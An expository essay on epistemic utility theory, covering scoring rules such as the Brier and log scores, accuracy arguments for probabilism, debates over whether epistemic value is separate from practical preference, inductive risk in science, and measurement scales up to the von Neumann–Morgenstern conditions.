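# Can epistemic value be quantified and kept separate from practical preferences?

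## Degrees of belief, scoring rules and the two claims at issue

Epistemic value is the value a belief has as a representation of how things are, apart from whether holding it is useful or pleasant. Philosophers traditionally approached it by asking why knowledge is better than a lucky true belief, or what justifies a belief. Since the late 1990s, some have taken a more mathematical approach called epistemic utility theory. They give each state of belief a number for how close it comes to the truth, much as an economist gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, and use these numbers to argue for rules of rational belief. Many add that their numbers, unlike the economist's, don't depend on what anyone wants. Critics doubt that epistemic value can be both quantified in this way and independent of what people want.

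Epistemic and practical assessment can conflict. The philosopher Allan Gibbard uses the example of a man who sees signs that his wife is having an affair. Suppose the signs are strong, and the man would be happier if he went on trusting her. He then has a practical reason to believe that she is faithful and an epistemic reason to believe that she is not. The happiness he would get from trusting her is not evidence about what she is doing. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) distinguishes prudential reasons for believing something, which concern the opinion's effect on one's happiness, from epistemic reasons, which concern its accuracy as a representation of the world.

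Accuracy also differs from support by the evidence. If the wife turns out to be faithful, her husband's suspicion was reasonable but inaccurate. The numbers in epistemic utility theory measure accuracy, and its defenders then try to use accuracy to explain why one should follow the evidence.

### Scoring a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are commonly measured through bets. *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996) uses the convention that someone equally willing to take either side of a bet on a proposition at odds of 3 to 1 has a credence of 0.75 in it. Nobody has a definite credence in every proposition, but assuming that people do makes the mathematics tractable. Joyce adopts this idealisation for most of his paper, though he calls it absurd as a description of real people.

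Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. On this view, a credence of 0.7 can be more or less accurate even though the proposition is either true or false. Joyce takes the distinction between guesses and estimates from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats is right or wrong, and a near miss is no better than a wild one. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number. If the player gets five hits, three was a better estimate than two or nine, and 3.27 can be a sensible estimate although no player ever gets 3.27 hits. For Joyce, accuracy is the closeness of a credence to the truth value, and inaccuracy is the opposite.

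A scoring rule turns this into a number by giving a credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true, so a lower score is better. (Some authors reverse the sign and speak of utilities, for which higher is better, but nothing of substance changes.) The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts such as "the chance of rain is 30%". It is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value. For a credence of 0.7 in rain, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

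The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to what turned out true. The same forecaster scores −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if it rains. If it stays dry, she scores −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, because her credence in dry weather was 0.3. A Brier score for a single credence never exceeds 1, but the log score grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches 0, so someone who was certain of a falsehood gets an infinite penalty.

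Several credences can be scored together by adding or averaging their individual scores. Once scores are combined, the choice of rule can change which forecaster did better. Suppose it rains on two days. One forecaster gave rain a credence of 0.05 on the first day and 0.95 on the second, while another gave it 0.3 on both. The first forecaster does better by the Brier score, with a total penalty of 0.905 against 0.98. She does worse by the log score, with about 3.05 against 2.41, because that rule penalizes her one bad miss so heavily.

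Before anyone knows the weather, a person can still work out what score she expects. The expected score of a credence is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by how likely she thinks the outcome is. With a credence of 0.7 in rain, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. She can also use her credence to assess others that she might have held instead. If p is her own credence and x is any alternative, the expected Brier score of x is

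p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain x, and the squared term is zero only when x equals p, so she expects any credence other than her own to score worse. This makes the scoring rule strictly proper, which means that anyone with probabilistic credences expects those credences, and no others, to get the best score. The log score is also strictly proper, but plain distance from the truth, without the squaring, is not, as the expected scores for someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain show.

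| Credence assessed | Brier score | Log score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Someone with a credence of 0.7 who measured inaccuracy by plain distance would expect a credence of 1 to be less inaccurate than her own. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a starker case. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the other two, for a total of 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in every colour is off by a total of 1. Plain distance therefore favours the second person whichever ball is drawn, even though she is certain that it will not be red, not green and not blue. The Brier score favours the first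 person, whose inaccuracy is 2/3 against the second person's 1.

So there are good reasons to want a strictly proper rule. But plain distance is a natural measure of how far one thing is from another, and Levinstein finds it hard to see how reflection on inaccuracy alone could exclude it. Requiring strict propriety also leaves infinitely many rules to choose from.

### From betting losses to accuracy

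Philosophers first used scoring rules to defend probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, a proposition that must be true has credence 1, no credence is below 0, and if A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. So the credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1.

The older defence is the betting argument (or Dutch book argument), which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti put forward independently in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and her credences set the prices at which she will trade. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. She has then spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Someone whose credences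 sum to less than 1 can lose in the same way by selling both tickets for less than a dollar in total. A person is safe from a sure loss of this kind if and only if her credences obey the laws of probability.

Joyce cites Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara's 1979 objection that a guaranteed loss is irrelevant to whether the beliefs behind it are true. Defenders of the betting argument reply, in an answer Joyce takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that the loss only dramatizes a deeper fault. The bettor values the same prospect differently depending on how someone describes it. Two tickets that together guarantee a dollar are worth exactly a dollar, yet she will pay $1.20 for them. Joyce accepts this reading but thinks the problem remains, because the inconsistency lies in what the bettor is willing to pay. It therefore belongs to her preferences, and the argument has not yet identified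 a fault in her beliefs themselves.

Joyce's alternative starts from another betting set-up that de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage devised. A miser who cares only about money receives a dollar and must assign a number to each proposition on a list. When the truth comes out, she pays a penalty that depends on the squared distance between her numbers and the truth values. De Finetti proved that if her numbers break the laws of probability, some other numbers that obey them would have cost her less in every possible case. Joyce keeps the structure of this argument but treats the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy instead of a loss of money.

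Suppose we measure the inaccuracy of a pair of credences by adding their Brier scores. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it rains, and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 if it does not. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not it rains, so epistemologists say that it accuracy-dominates the first. Credences that sum to less than 1 are dominated too. In Joyce's own example, credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation are less accurate than 0.7 and 0.3, whether the proposition is true or false.

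A graph shows why, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The two possible states of the weather are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the laws of probability form the straight line between them. Any pair off the line, such as (0.6, 0.6), has a nearest point on it, here (0.5, 0.5). The step to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem it reduces the squared distance to each corner by the squared length of the step. In this example the reduction is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50.

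Joyce argues from dominance rather than from the rule that people should minimise their expected inaccuracy, because an expectation is an average weighted by the person's own credences. If someone's credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.2, the calculation no longer gives an average. Assuming that it still guides her would take for granted the laws that the argument is supposed to establish. A dominance argument uses no weights, since the better option is better in every case.

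The argument also has to show that credences on the line are not dominated, since otherwise it would count everyone's credences as irrational. If some alternative scored better than a probabilistic set of credences in every possible case, it would also score better on average, so the person holding those credences would expect it to beat her own, which strict propriety rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the result generally: on any continuous, strictly proper measure for a whole set of credences, each non-probabilistic set is dominated by some probabilistic set, and no probabilistic set is dominated. The log score therefore agrees with the Brier score about the example above, giving a penalty of about 1.43 to credences of 0.6 and 0.6 and about 1.39 to credences of 0.5 and 0.5.

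Penalising inaccuracy instead of taking money creates a difficulty, which Joyce acknowledges. De Finetti and Savage could pick any penalty they liked, because a miser will try to keep her money under whatever rule they impose. But a person who cares about accuracy has no reason to minimise a penalty unless it really measures inaccuracy, so the argument needs an independent account of which functions do that. Joyce offered a list of conditions in 1998, but in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) he conceded that he had not justified all of them well and that they were stronger than he needed.

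### The separation claim and the measurability claim

The accuracy argument leaves open whether anything besides accuracy matters epistemically. Veritism is the view that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value. A veritist can agree that it is good to follow the evidence, but she must explain why in terms of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* suggests doing this by collecting accuracy arguments for one principle of good reasoning after another, including the rule for revising credences in the light of new evidence. Joyce was more cautious in 2009, calling accuracy an overriding epistemic value but allowing that there might be others.

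In *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019) attribute two further claims, both independent of veritism, to the whole research programme. The separation claim is that epistemic value does not depend on anyone's practical preferences. The measurability claim is that epistemic value can be represented by numbers whose differences and averages mean something. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call the separation claim "epistemic puritanism" and argue that it undermines the measurability claim.

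The measurability claim requires more than a ranking. For a single credence, plain distance is the square root of the Brier score, so once the truth is known the two measures always agree about which of two credences was closer, but they can disagree about how much closer. In the earlier move from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5, if it rains, the credence in rain becomes less accurate and the credence in no rain more accurate. On the Brier score the loss is 0.09 and the gain 0.11, so the move improves total accuracy. On plain distance both are 0.1, so total accuracy stays the same, and no other pair of credences does better than 0.6 and 0.6 both when it rains and when it doesn't. The accuracy argument for probabilism thus depends on how large the differences are, and anyone who relies on it has to explain what makes one way of measuring them correct.

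Joyce knew that this assumes a lot. In 1998 he wrote that the concept of accuracy might be too vague to measure exactly, and in 2009 he called a measurable epistemic goodness a "useful fiction". Because of this vagueness, he looked for results that hold on every reasonable way of making the concept precise. He would then not have to choose between the Brier score and the log score, though each precise version would still be a numerical measure.

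The separation claim covers at least three different ideas, and people who seem to disagree about it sometimes have different ones in mind.

The weakest separation claim is that epistemic assessment concerns how well a belief fits the facts, while practical assessment concerns the consequences of holding it. The husband in Gibbard's example illustrates the difference. Few writers on either side of the dispute would reject this claim, but Joyce reports that some of the older probabilists did. They denied that a set of beliefs could have epistemic merits beyond its prudential merits. Joyce replied that this amounts to denying that traditional epistemology has a subject.

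A separation of measure goes further, requiring that the score itself not depend on anyone's interests. If the husband and a stranger on the train both have a credence of 0.8 that the wife is having an affair, they get the same score, even though the answer matters enormously to the husband and not at all to the stranger. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler read Joyce as committed to this, because he means his conditions on a measure of accuracy to hold regardless of what anyone prefers. They think this version of separation cannot be combined with measurability.

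A further separation, that of source, concerns why accuracy is worth having. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* calls something finally valuable if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumentally valuable if it brings about something else of value. Those who separate the source hold that the value of accuracy does not derive from its usefulness. Levinstein, for the purposes of his paper, grounds all value in practical value. He still agrees that accuracy is the only epistemic good, and he calls epistemic value "quasi-separable" from practical value because one can assess a credence without having a particular decision in mind. On his account, however, the decisions a person expects to face determine which scoring rule is right for her, so he gives up the separation of measure as well. A more radical position denies the value altogether. In *The Value of Truth*,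 Loewer (1993) quotes Stephen Stich as saying that most of us, on reflection, will find neither intrinsic nor instrumental value in having true beliefs, a claim Loewer calls astonishing.

Joyce's early paper explains less about why believers should aim at truth than its title might suggest. He lists three accounts: believers have an intellectual duty to aim at truth, an attitude without this aim would not be a belief, and the aim is built into the practice of calling people justified or rational. None of the three appeals to usefulness, and he says that his argument does not require choosing between them.

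The separation of source can also hold without the separation of measure. A person might care about the truth for its own sake and still care more about some truths than others, or dread a confident mistake more than her neighbour does. The source of the value would then not be practical, but the measure would vary with her attitudes. Levinstein describes a position of this sort, on which a scoring rule reflects an agent's own epistemic values, and he thinks that Joyce at least leaned towards it in 2009. Whether this position is consistent with the separation claim depends on what "practical" means. The claim as stated above excludes only preferences for things such as money or comfort, while the puritanism that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler attack excludes all subjective preferences, including curiosity.

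## The cost of error against the cost of missing a truth

Of two people with the same evidence, the one who dreads mistakes more may believe less. This is easiest to see with all-or-nothing belief, where a person believes a proposition, disbelieves it or suspends judgment. William James argued in "The Will to Believe" (1897) that anyone forming such beliefs has two goals: "Believe truth! Shun error!" A person could fully meet the first by believing everything or the second by believing nothing, but everyone has to settle somewhere in between. James thought that a person's choice expresses her "passional life", meaning her feelings and temperament.

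### When a belief is worth the risk

Suppose that a true belief is worth R to her, that a false one costs her W, and that suspending judgment is worth 0. (These are values, so here higher is better.) If the proposition has probability p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W. This is above zero, and so beats suspending judgment, exactly when

p > W/(R + W).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to R, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If an error is as bad as a truth is good, the threshold is 0.5, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The same arithmetic applies when a student, or a language model in training, loses marks for wrong answers but can decline to answer.

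Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, uses the example of a ball about to be drawn at random from an urn with seven purple balls and three green ones. Suppose one person has an R of 2 and a W of 3, which makes her threshold 0.6. Believing that the ball will be purple has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 for her, so she should believe it. Her friend also has a W of 3 but an R of only 1, which makes his threshold 0.75. For him the same belief has an expected value of −0.2, so he should suspend judgment, even though they agree on the probability and on every fact about the urn. Thomas Kelly argues in this way that the same evidence can make different beliefs rational for different people, and Pettigrew thinks the argument succeeds for all-or-nothing belief.

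Lotteries create a problem for the threshold. Suppose 1,000 tickets have an equal chance of winning a single prize, and W is 99 times R, which puts the threshold at 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so the person should believe of every ticket that it will lose, although she knows that one of them will win. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, raises this paradox against rules that tie acceptance to a fixed probability. Increasing W doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs in a bigger lottery. If W is smaller than R, the threshold falls below 0.5, and believing that a fair coin will land heads and believing that it will land tails each have a positive expected value. Consistency therefore gives a reason to set W above R, but it doesn't determine how far above.

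### Levi's epistemic utilities

A large W might reflect the money a mistake would cost, or only a dislike of being wrong. Isaac Levi, an American pragmatist philosopher, worked out in detail how the ratio could depend on cognitive aims alone. According to Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Levi held that the costs of error in a statistical inquiry can express scientific values distinct from economic, ethical or political ones.

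Levi's inquirer wants answers that are true and informative. Informative answers rule more out, so they are more likely to be false, and she has to trade one aim against the other. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, reduces the expected epistemic utility of accepting an answer A to

Q(A) − qM(A),

where Q(A) is the inquirer's credence in A and M(A), in the simplest case, is the fraction of the possible answers that A leaves open. The number q, between 0 and 1, is her boldness. In Olsson's example, a chemist wonders what colour a liquid will turn. Her credences are 0.9 in red, 0.09 in white and 0.01 in blue.

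| Answer accepted | Boldness 0.3 | Boldness 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Red or white | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Red, white or blue (suspending judgment) | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With a boldness of 0.3, she should accept that the liquid will turn red. With a boldness of 0.2, she should accept only that it will turn red or white, and she may want to run the experiment.

Levi's formula still contains James's trade-off. Compared with suspending judgment altogether, accepting A gains q(1 − M(A)) if A is true and loses 1 − q(1 − M(A)) if A is false. Substituting these for R and W gives a threshold of 1 − q(1 − M(A)), which is 0.8 for "red" at a boldness of q = 0.3. The threshold is therefore lower for bolder inquirers and for more informative answers.

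The formula doesn't include money or comfort, so the ratio is epistemic in one good sense. But the evidence doesn't determine q. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)*, a survey of this approach, ends by observing that cognitive preferences are still preferences and always belong to a particular agent. So the value may come from a source separate from practical life while its measure still varies from person to person.

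Practical interests can also influence what someone should accept through her choice of question. Suppose the chemist has a boldness of 0.25. If she asks which of the three colours the liquid will turn, she should accept "red or white", which scores 0.823 against 0.817 for "red". If she asks only whether it will turn red, there are two possible answers instead of three, and she should accept "red", which scores 0.775 against 0.75 for suspending judgment. Her credences and boldness are the same in both cases. Levi counts the choice of question as a cognitive value judgment, but a dyer who needs red cloth has a commercial reason to ask the second question.

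### Whether accepting a hypothesis is an ethical decision

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job, and evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". Rudner didn't rest his case on scientists' choice of which problems to study, since his opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts.

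One of Rudner's examples is the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would want to be much surer of this than of the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project physicists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Ordinary statistical tests raise the same issue, because a researcher has to choose a significance level, which sets how often she is prepared to mistake chance for a real effect. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. Philosophers call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk, a name that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to a phrase of the philosopher Carl Hempel.

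It is hard to deny that someone who accepts an uncertain hypothesis has treated the evidence as sufficient. Rudner's critics have argued instead that scientists do not need to accept hypotheses, or that ethics does not have to set the standard when they do.

Richard Jeffrey took the first course. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) points out that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify what anyone will do with the vaccine. A physician might give it to children, or a vet might give it to pet monkeys. Suppose tests make the hypothesis 0.999 probable. If the physician's ratio of W to R is 9,999 to 1, her threshold is 0.9999 and she should not use the vaccine. If the vet's ratio is 99 to 1, his threshold is 0.99 and he should use it. A scientist would therefore mislead the physician by accepting the hypothesis and the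 vet by rejecting it. The strictest standard that any user might need would be too strict for everyone else. A scientific law bears on so many decisions that it has no single cost of error. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report the probability and let each user apply her own values.

Jeffrey concedes that this looks little like science as we know it. Physics books state Maxwell's equations as laws and don't attach a probability to them. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Mapping Ignorance quotes, gives this more weight. He notes that the history of science mostly records what scientists asserted and why, and seldom records their probabilities, so a philosophy of science without acceptance can explain little about most of the judgments scientists have made.

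In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published in 1960), Levi tries to show that scientists can accept hypotheses without making ethical judgments. He argues that a person can accept a hypothesis without a practical aim, and that accepting it doesn't commit her to acting on it for any particular purpose. Science has its own standards of inference, which may include a minimum probability for acceptance. A scientist makes a value judgment when she commits to those standards, but she needn't make another each time she applies them.

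Audi defends a similar position using Rudner's drug example. A scientist might accept that the drug is not toxic and still refuse to support its general use until there have been more tests. In an emergency, with her own life at stake, she might take it. She accepts the same claim in both cases, but the evidence may be good enough for one action and not for the other. Audi grants that adopting a standard such as "accept nothing less probable than 0.99" is an evaluation, but he denies that Rudner has shown it to be a moral one.

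I find this distinction convincing as far as it goes.

Levi's reply defeats the claim that each acceptance needs its own ethical judgment, but it doesn't explain why the minimum probability for acceptance should be 0.99 and not 0.95. Levi left open whether the standards of science fix the same minimum for every investigator, and in his later theory inquirers can differ in boldness. Rudner's argument is strongest where accepting a hypothesis and acting on it are the same act, as when a factory inspector passes a batch for sale. The wider dispute continues, with Stamenkovic (2023) arguing that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values on what they accept, without expecting to exclude it.

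Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that anyone who determines that a hypothesis has probability p thereby accepts another hypothesis: that its probability is p. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his view.

The rejoinder is weaker against having a credence than against publishing one. A forecaster can have a credence of 0.7 in rain without accepting a proposition about her credence. Otherwise, she would presumably also have to accept a proposition about how probable that one was, and so on without end. But when she publishes a figure, she has to decide which model to trust and when to stop checking, and other people may suffer if she decides badly. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value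 judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

### Whether credences escape

A person with credences doesn't have to choose between believing and suspending judgment, but she might still be more or less cautious. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz considers two people with the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win. The other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. If their different priorities could make both credences rational, the case would resemble a choice of snacks, where one person should order fries and another ice cream because their tastes differ.

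Horowitz argues that the comparison between diners and voters fails if both voters use strictly proper scoring rules. Each voter expects her own credence to score best, and would still expect this if she adopted the other's rule. So the voters could swap rules without changing what they should think, unlike the diners, who should order differently if they swapped tastes.

The earlier threshold helps to show why. Suppose someone is considering raising her credence slightly from x. On the Brier score, her penalty falls at a rate of 2(1 − x) if the proposition is true and rises at a rate of 2x if it is false. Substituting these rates for R and W gives a threshold of 2x/(2(1 − x) + 2x) = x, so the increase lowers her expected penalty only if the proposition's probability is above x. The log score's rates, 1/x and 1/(1 − x), are much steeper near certainty, but the threshold is again x. The same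 is true of every strictly proper rule with smooth penalties. Such rules can differ in how much a small change matters at each credence, but not in the ratio of gain to loss there.

To let the ratio vary, she would have to give up strict propriety. She could use plain distance with James's weights, so that her penalty is R(1 − x) for a truth and Wx for a falsehood. She would then expect to do best with a credence of 1 whenever the probability is above W/(R + W), and a credence of 0 whenever it is below. Her attitude to error would matter again, but she would return to something like all-or-nothing belief. Horowitz adds that such rules make it hard to learn. Citing the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, Horowitz describes someone who should jump to a conclusion now despite knowing that more evidence will arrive in an hour.

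New evidence doesn't help the two voters either. Conditionalization is the rule that when a person learns E, her new credence in each proposition should equal her earlier credence in it given E. All strictly proper scoring rules favour updating this way. So if two people conditionalize on the same poll and end up at 0.7 and 0.6, they must have started with different credences about what such a poll would show.

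Horowitz also discusses a case, adapted from the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which the choice of scoring rule does matter. An evil scientist will change someone's credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and lets her choose which. On the Brier score, her expected inaccuracy is 0.22 either way, so she has no preference. On the log score, it is about 0.632 for 0.6 and 0.639 for 0.8, so she should choose 0.6, the more cautious credence. Horowitz replies that neither option is fully rational, and that the case is too unlike ordinary disagreement to support James. This seems right about the election. But the case also shows that her argument concerns which credence to have, and that the measure of inaccuracy can still depend on attitudes to error, because two people can agree that 0.7 is the best credence and disagree about how bad each alternative would be.

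### Risk in the choice of initial credences

Pettigrew accepts that attitudes to risk can't make different credences permissible through the scoring rule. He thinks they matter earlier, when a person chooses her priors, the credences she has before any evidence. She can't choose these by minimising her expected inaccuracy, because she doesn't yet have any probabilities to calculate it with. Pettigrew therefore uses the generalised Hurwicz criterion, which doesn't need probabilities. Under the original criterion, a person gives weight λ to each option's best possible outcome and 1 − λ to its worst, then chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Under the generalised version, she ranks all of an option's outcomes from best to worst and gives each position its own weight. The more weight she gives to the better outcomes, the more inclined she is to take risks.

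When there are only two outcomes, the two versions coincide. Suppose a person must choose a prior x for rain, with 1 − x for no rain, and measures inaccuracy by the Brier score. If x is at least 0.5, the best outcome for her is rain, with a penalty of (1 − x)², and the worst is dry weather, with a penalty of x². She wants to minimise

λ(1 − x)² + (1 − λ)x².

This is the formula for an expected Brier score with λ in place of a credence, so if λ is 0.7, its minimum is at x = 0.7. By symmetry, a prior of 0.3 does equally well, and she may choose either. If λ is 0.5 or less, the only permissible prior is 0.5.

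After this first step, Pettigrew has everyone minimise expected inaccuracy in the usual way, by conditionalizing. Suppose the sky then darkens, and dark skies are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. A prior of 0.5 for rain rises to about 0.67, 0.7 to about 0.82, and 0.3 to about 0.46. Pettigrew counts all three new credences as rational responses to the same evidence.

Horowitz notes that this approach requires different decision rules at different stages of a person's life, whereas practical values influence choices throughout. Pettigrew changes the rule because probabilities become available only once the person has priors. Horowitz also doubts that differences between priors are differences in value. She argues that if priors are simply credences, then saying that people may start with different ones assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Pettigrew can reply that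 he derives the priors from λ, which is not itself a credence.

An older objection of Jeffrey's is harder to answer. He objected that the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which considers only the worst outcome, and the opposite rule, which considers only the best, both assume that nature is sensitive to human likes and dislikes. A milder version of this objection applies to the person with a λ of 0.7. If she chooses a prior of 0.7 for rain, she gives rain more weight because rain would make her accurate, and if she chooses 0.3, she gives dry weather more weight for the same reason. Pettigrew can reply that λ represents her attitude to risk and is not an opinion about the weather, but it still leads her to form one.

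On Pettigrew's account, two people could agree on the Brier score and still reach different credences, so he can keep preferences out of the measure while letting them influence the choice of priors. He still has to average penalties to compare priors, and the result depends on the sizes of the differences between the penalties.

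## What it takes to measure a value

Anyone who averages penalties needs numbers that carry more information than a ranking. Psychologists and statisticians express this by distinguishing types of scale.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the ranking is based on a scratch test, in which a harder mineral scratches a softer one. The numbers record only this order, so a geologist could replace 1, 2, 3 with 1, 4, 9 without losing any information. On an ordinal scale like this one, it makes no sense to ask whether the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 9 to 10.

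Celsius is an interval scale. To convert it to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount and then adding a constant is called a positive linear transformation. It preserves ratios of differences. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as big as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

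The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced these names in the 1940s. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he defined each type of scale by the changes that turn one legitimate set of numbers into another, and argued that researchers should use only statistics that survive those changes. Renumbering a list without changing its order keeps the same item in the middle, but it can change where the average falls among the items. Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's scheme as a guide to data analysis, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the classic criticisms. But for expected values, the problem is simple arithmetic.

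Suppose someone likes oranges best, then apples, then bananas. One shop certainly has apples. Another has a 40% chance of having oranges and otherwise sells only bananas. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler mention two ways of assigning numbers to a ranking, from worst to best: 0, 1, 2 and 2, 4, 8. The first shop has the higher expected value under the first assignment, and the second shop has the higher expected value under the second.

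| Values of banana, apple, orange | Shop with apples | Shop that may have oranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5, 15, 25 | 15 | 13 |

Multiplying the first row by 10 and adding 5 gives the last row, and the same shop still has the better average. Every positive linear transformation preserves this ranking, because the constant adds the same amount to both averages and the positive multiplier changes the size of the gap between them but not its direction. Expected values therefore need at least an interval scale.

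### Two measures that agree on every ranking

The same problem arises for accuracy. Plain distance (absolute error) and the Brier score (squared error) always give the same ranking of two credences in a proposition by closeness to the truth, even when the proposition is true in one case and false in the other. For example, a credence of 0.8 in rain on a rainy day is more accurate than a credence of 0.3 in rain on a dry day. The errors are 0.2 and 0.3 by plain distance, and 0.04 and 0.09 by the Brier score.

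Yet someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects a credence of 1 to do best on plain distance, but expects her own credence to do best on the Brier score. Moving from 0.7 to 1 reduces the plain distance by 0.3 if it rains and increases it by 0.3 if it doesn't. Because rain is more likely, she expects the move to help. On the Brier score, the same move gains only 0.09 if it rains and loses 0.51 if it doesn't.

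If she cubes the distance instead of squaring it, she expects a credence of about 0.60 to do best. She can make any credence above 0.5 come out best by choosing a suitable power, and the choice doesn't change which of two credences is closer to the truth. Judgments about closeness therefore don't settle which credence she should expect to be best, so a defence of strictly proper rules needs something more.

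### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Economists faced a similar problem with preferences. A person's choice of an orange over an apple doesn't show how much more she likes the orange. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a solution in 1944 by considering choices between lotteries, which award prizes with known probabilities.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler illustrate the idea with two fruit lotteries. In one, a coin toss decides between an apple and an orange. In the other, the player rolls a die and gets nothing on a six and an orange otherwise. Two people who both prefer oranges to apples, and apples to nothing, may choose differently. Someone who likes oranges only slightly more than apples will take the coin toss, while someone who likes them much more may roll the die and risk getting nothing.

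To measure the strength of her preference, we can give "nothing" a value of 0 and an orange a value of 1, then vary the chance of winning an orange until she is indifferent between that gamble and getting an apple for sure. If she is indifferent at a 60% chance, an apple has a value of 0.6. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 and the die roll about 0.83, so she should choose the die roll. If an apple were worth 0.9 to her, the coin toss would be worth 0.95, so she should choose the coin toss.

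The method works only if her preferences meet four conditions.

Totality requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to satisfy if preference means what someone would choose if forced to take one. But people forced to choose may have no idea which option is better. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a doctor and a rock star, who may think that neither career is better but that they aren't equally good.

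Transitivity requires that if a person prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to a banana, she also prefers an orange to a banana. The usual defence of this requirement is the money pump. Suppose she has the first two preferences but prefers the banana to the orange, and would pay a cent for each swap she likes. A trader could take her from banana to apple to orange and back to banana, leaving her with the fruit she started with and three cents less.

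Continuity excludes infinitely strong preferences. If she ranks an orange above an apple and an apple above nothing, she must prefer some gamble between an orange and nothing to the apple, and prefer the apple to some other such gamble. Otherwise, the search for a gamble she values exactly as much as the apple might never succeed. The standard reply to someone who hates apples too much to accept any risk of getting one is that people accept a slight risk of death when they cross busy streets for small rewards, and an apple is hardly worse than death. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler present this argument without endorsing it, since they think rational people must sometimes violate continuity.

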